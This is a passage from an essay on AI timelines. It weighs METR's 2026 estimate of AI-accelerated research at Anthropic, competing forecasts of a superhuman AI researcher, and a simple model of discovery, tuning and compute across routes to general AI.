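Cotra now works at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. On 5 November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They concluded that its models are improving on well-specified tests roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI does part of the work.

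Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate's plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI speeds up the company's research but said it was hard to know by how much.

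If AI makes all research *s* times as fast, the time left for discovery and tuning becomes (*D* + *T*)/*s*. The tolerance argument then implies a smaller reduction in the timeline. For example, cutting tuning from six years to two saves four years at the original pace, but only two years if research is twice as fast.

The assessment changed several forecasts within days. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines were only slightly shorter than before. Kokotajlo, whose timelines were the shortest, gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all say that a superhuman AI researcher will probably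 arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They calculate that AI is already making progress 1.7 times as fast, a level that *AI 2027* had predicted for five months later.

These forecasts no longer use the brain as a reference point. In their August update, Lifland and colleagues preferred to measure how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it, and to extrapolate the excess over 1. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast, the excess is 0.5. Each time the excess doubles, the speed-up rises, first to 2, then 3, then 5. The forecast date for automated coding is when the speed-up reaches the level at which a company would rather dismiss its human programmers than give up AI.

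Other forecasters are less sure about 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. Cotra said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but she called for far more concrete evidence. According to Mother Jones, people who worry about such risks usually put the timeline at a few years, not a few months.

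Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives a more substantial reason for doubt. Many forecasts extrapolate the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long a person would need. The benchmarks tend to use tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed, but real work is messier. Naam argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict.

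If Lifland and colleagues are right, so little time is left that easier tuning could not save much of it. If Naam is right, more work remains, but some of it may be making AI reliable in messy conditions. That would partly be a matter of tuning, which would make premise 4 more plausible. The brain's tolerance would still be weak evidence of how long this work takes, because developers would be tuning AI systems rather than brains.

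### Several routes to one result

Language models now prove major theorems and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This counts against Byrnes's expectation that they would remain research aids comparable to a search engine. But he set a higher standard for general intelligence, such as founding and building a billion-dollar company without human help.

Nobody built these systems by copying the brain's algorithm. Even if the cortex works much like a transformer, as one of Byrnes's readers suggested, engineers didn't need to know that to build one.

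The model therefore needs more than one route. If route *i* needs *Dᵢ* years of discovery, *Tᵢ* years of tuning and *Cᵢ* years to get enough computation, the first system arrives after

minᵢ max(*Dᵢ* + *Tᵢ*, *Cᵢ*)

years. Suppose the brain-like route would take 45 years and language models take 12. If tuning a brain-like system turns out to be easy, its date moves from year 45 to year 40, but the first system still arrives in year 12.

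The success of language models confirms part of what Ngo expected, since at least one powerful learning method was forgiving enough for engineers to improve it steadily from a rough idea. But this is weak evidence that the brain's algorithm would be equally forgiving. Researchers have tried many approaches to AI since the 1950s and have put most of their effort into the ones that gave encouraging results early. Forgiving approaches are more likely to give such results, so the first one to succeed will probably be easier to tune than most, just as evolution tends to find robust designs first.

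It also doesn't prove that the brain's algorithm was unnecessary for everything brains do. That depends on whether language models already have artificial general intelligence (AGI) or will soon get it. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*. But people still learn new skills from much less data than AI does, and Naam's figures suggest that AI still struggles with long, messy work.

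### If language models fall short

The tolerance argument matters most if language models stall and their successor resembles the brain. Before leaving Meta in 2025, the AI researcher Yann LeCun said nobody would reach human-level AI just by making language models larger. Sutskever thinks 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling and that AI has returned to an age of research, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. In the 2025 interview with Patel, he guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

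In this case a lack of computation is unlikely to cause a long delay. Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that past approaches took years to mature mainly because companies had to scale up, and they have now done so. If someone found a better approach in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly train a model the size of a human brain. The date of a working system would then depend on how long tuning took. A discovery in 2030 would lead to a working system in 2045 if tuning took 15 years and in 2033 if it took three.

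Alexander also thinks that leading companies won't risk much on a new approach while larger language models keep getting better, which would delay the discovery of one. But smaller companies are already trying new approaches. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count of 29 new AI research companies that raised $23 billion over two years. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $8 billion by October 2026.

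Sutskever was more specific about his research in July 2026 than in the interview, saying that it focuses on "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions", according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. The deal with Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, was expected to increase his company's computing power tenfold. In Nvidia's announcement, Sutskever said his company had "research that is worthy of scaling up".

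If he is right, the company has made at least part of a discovery and now has to find out how well it scales. Its progress could be a more direct test of Ngo's second claim than language models are, because its engineers would be tuning ideas taken from the brain. But the company keeps its research secret, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether a delay comes from bad settings or from a bad idea.
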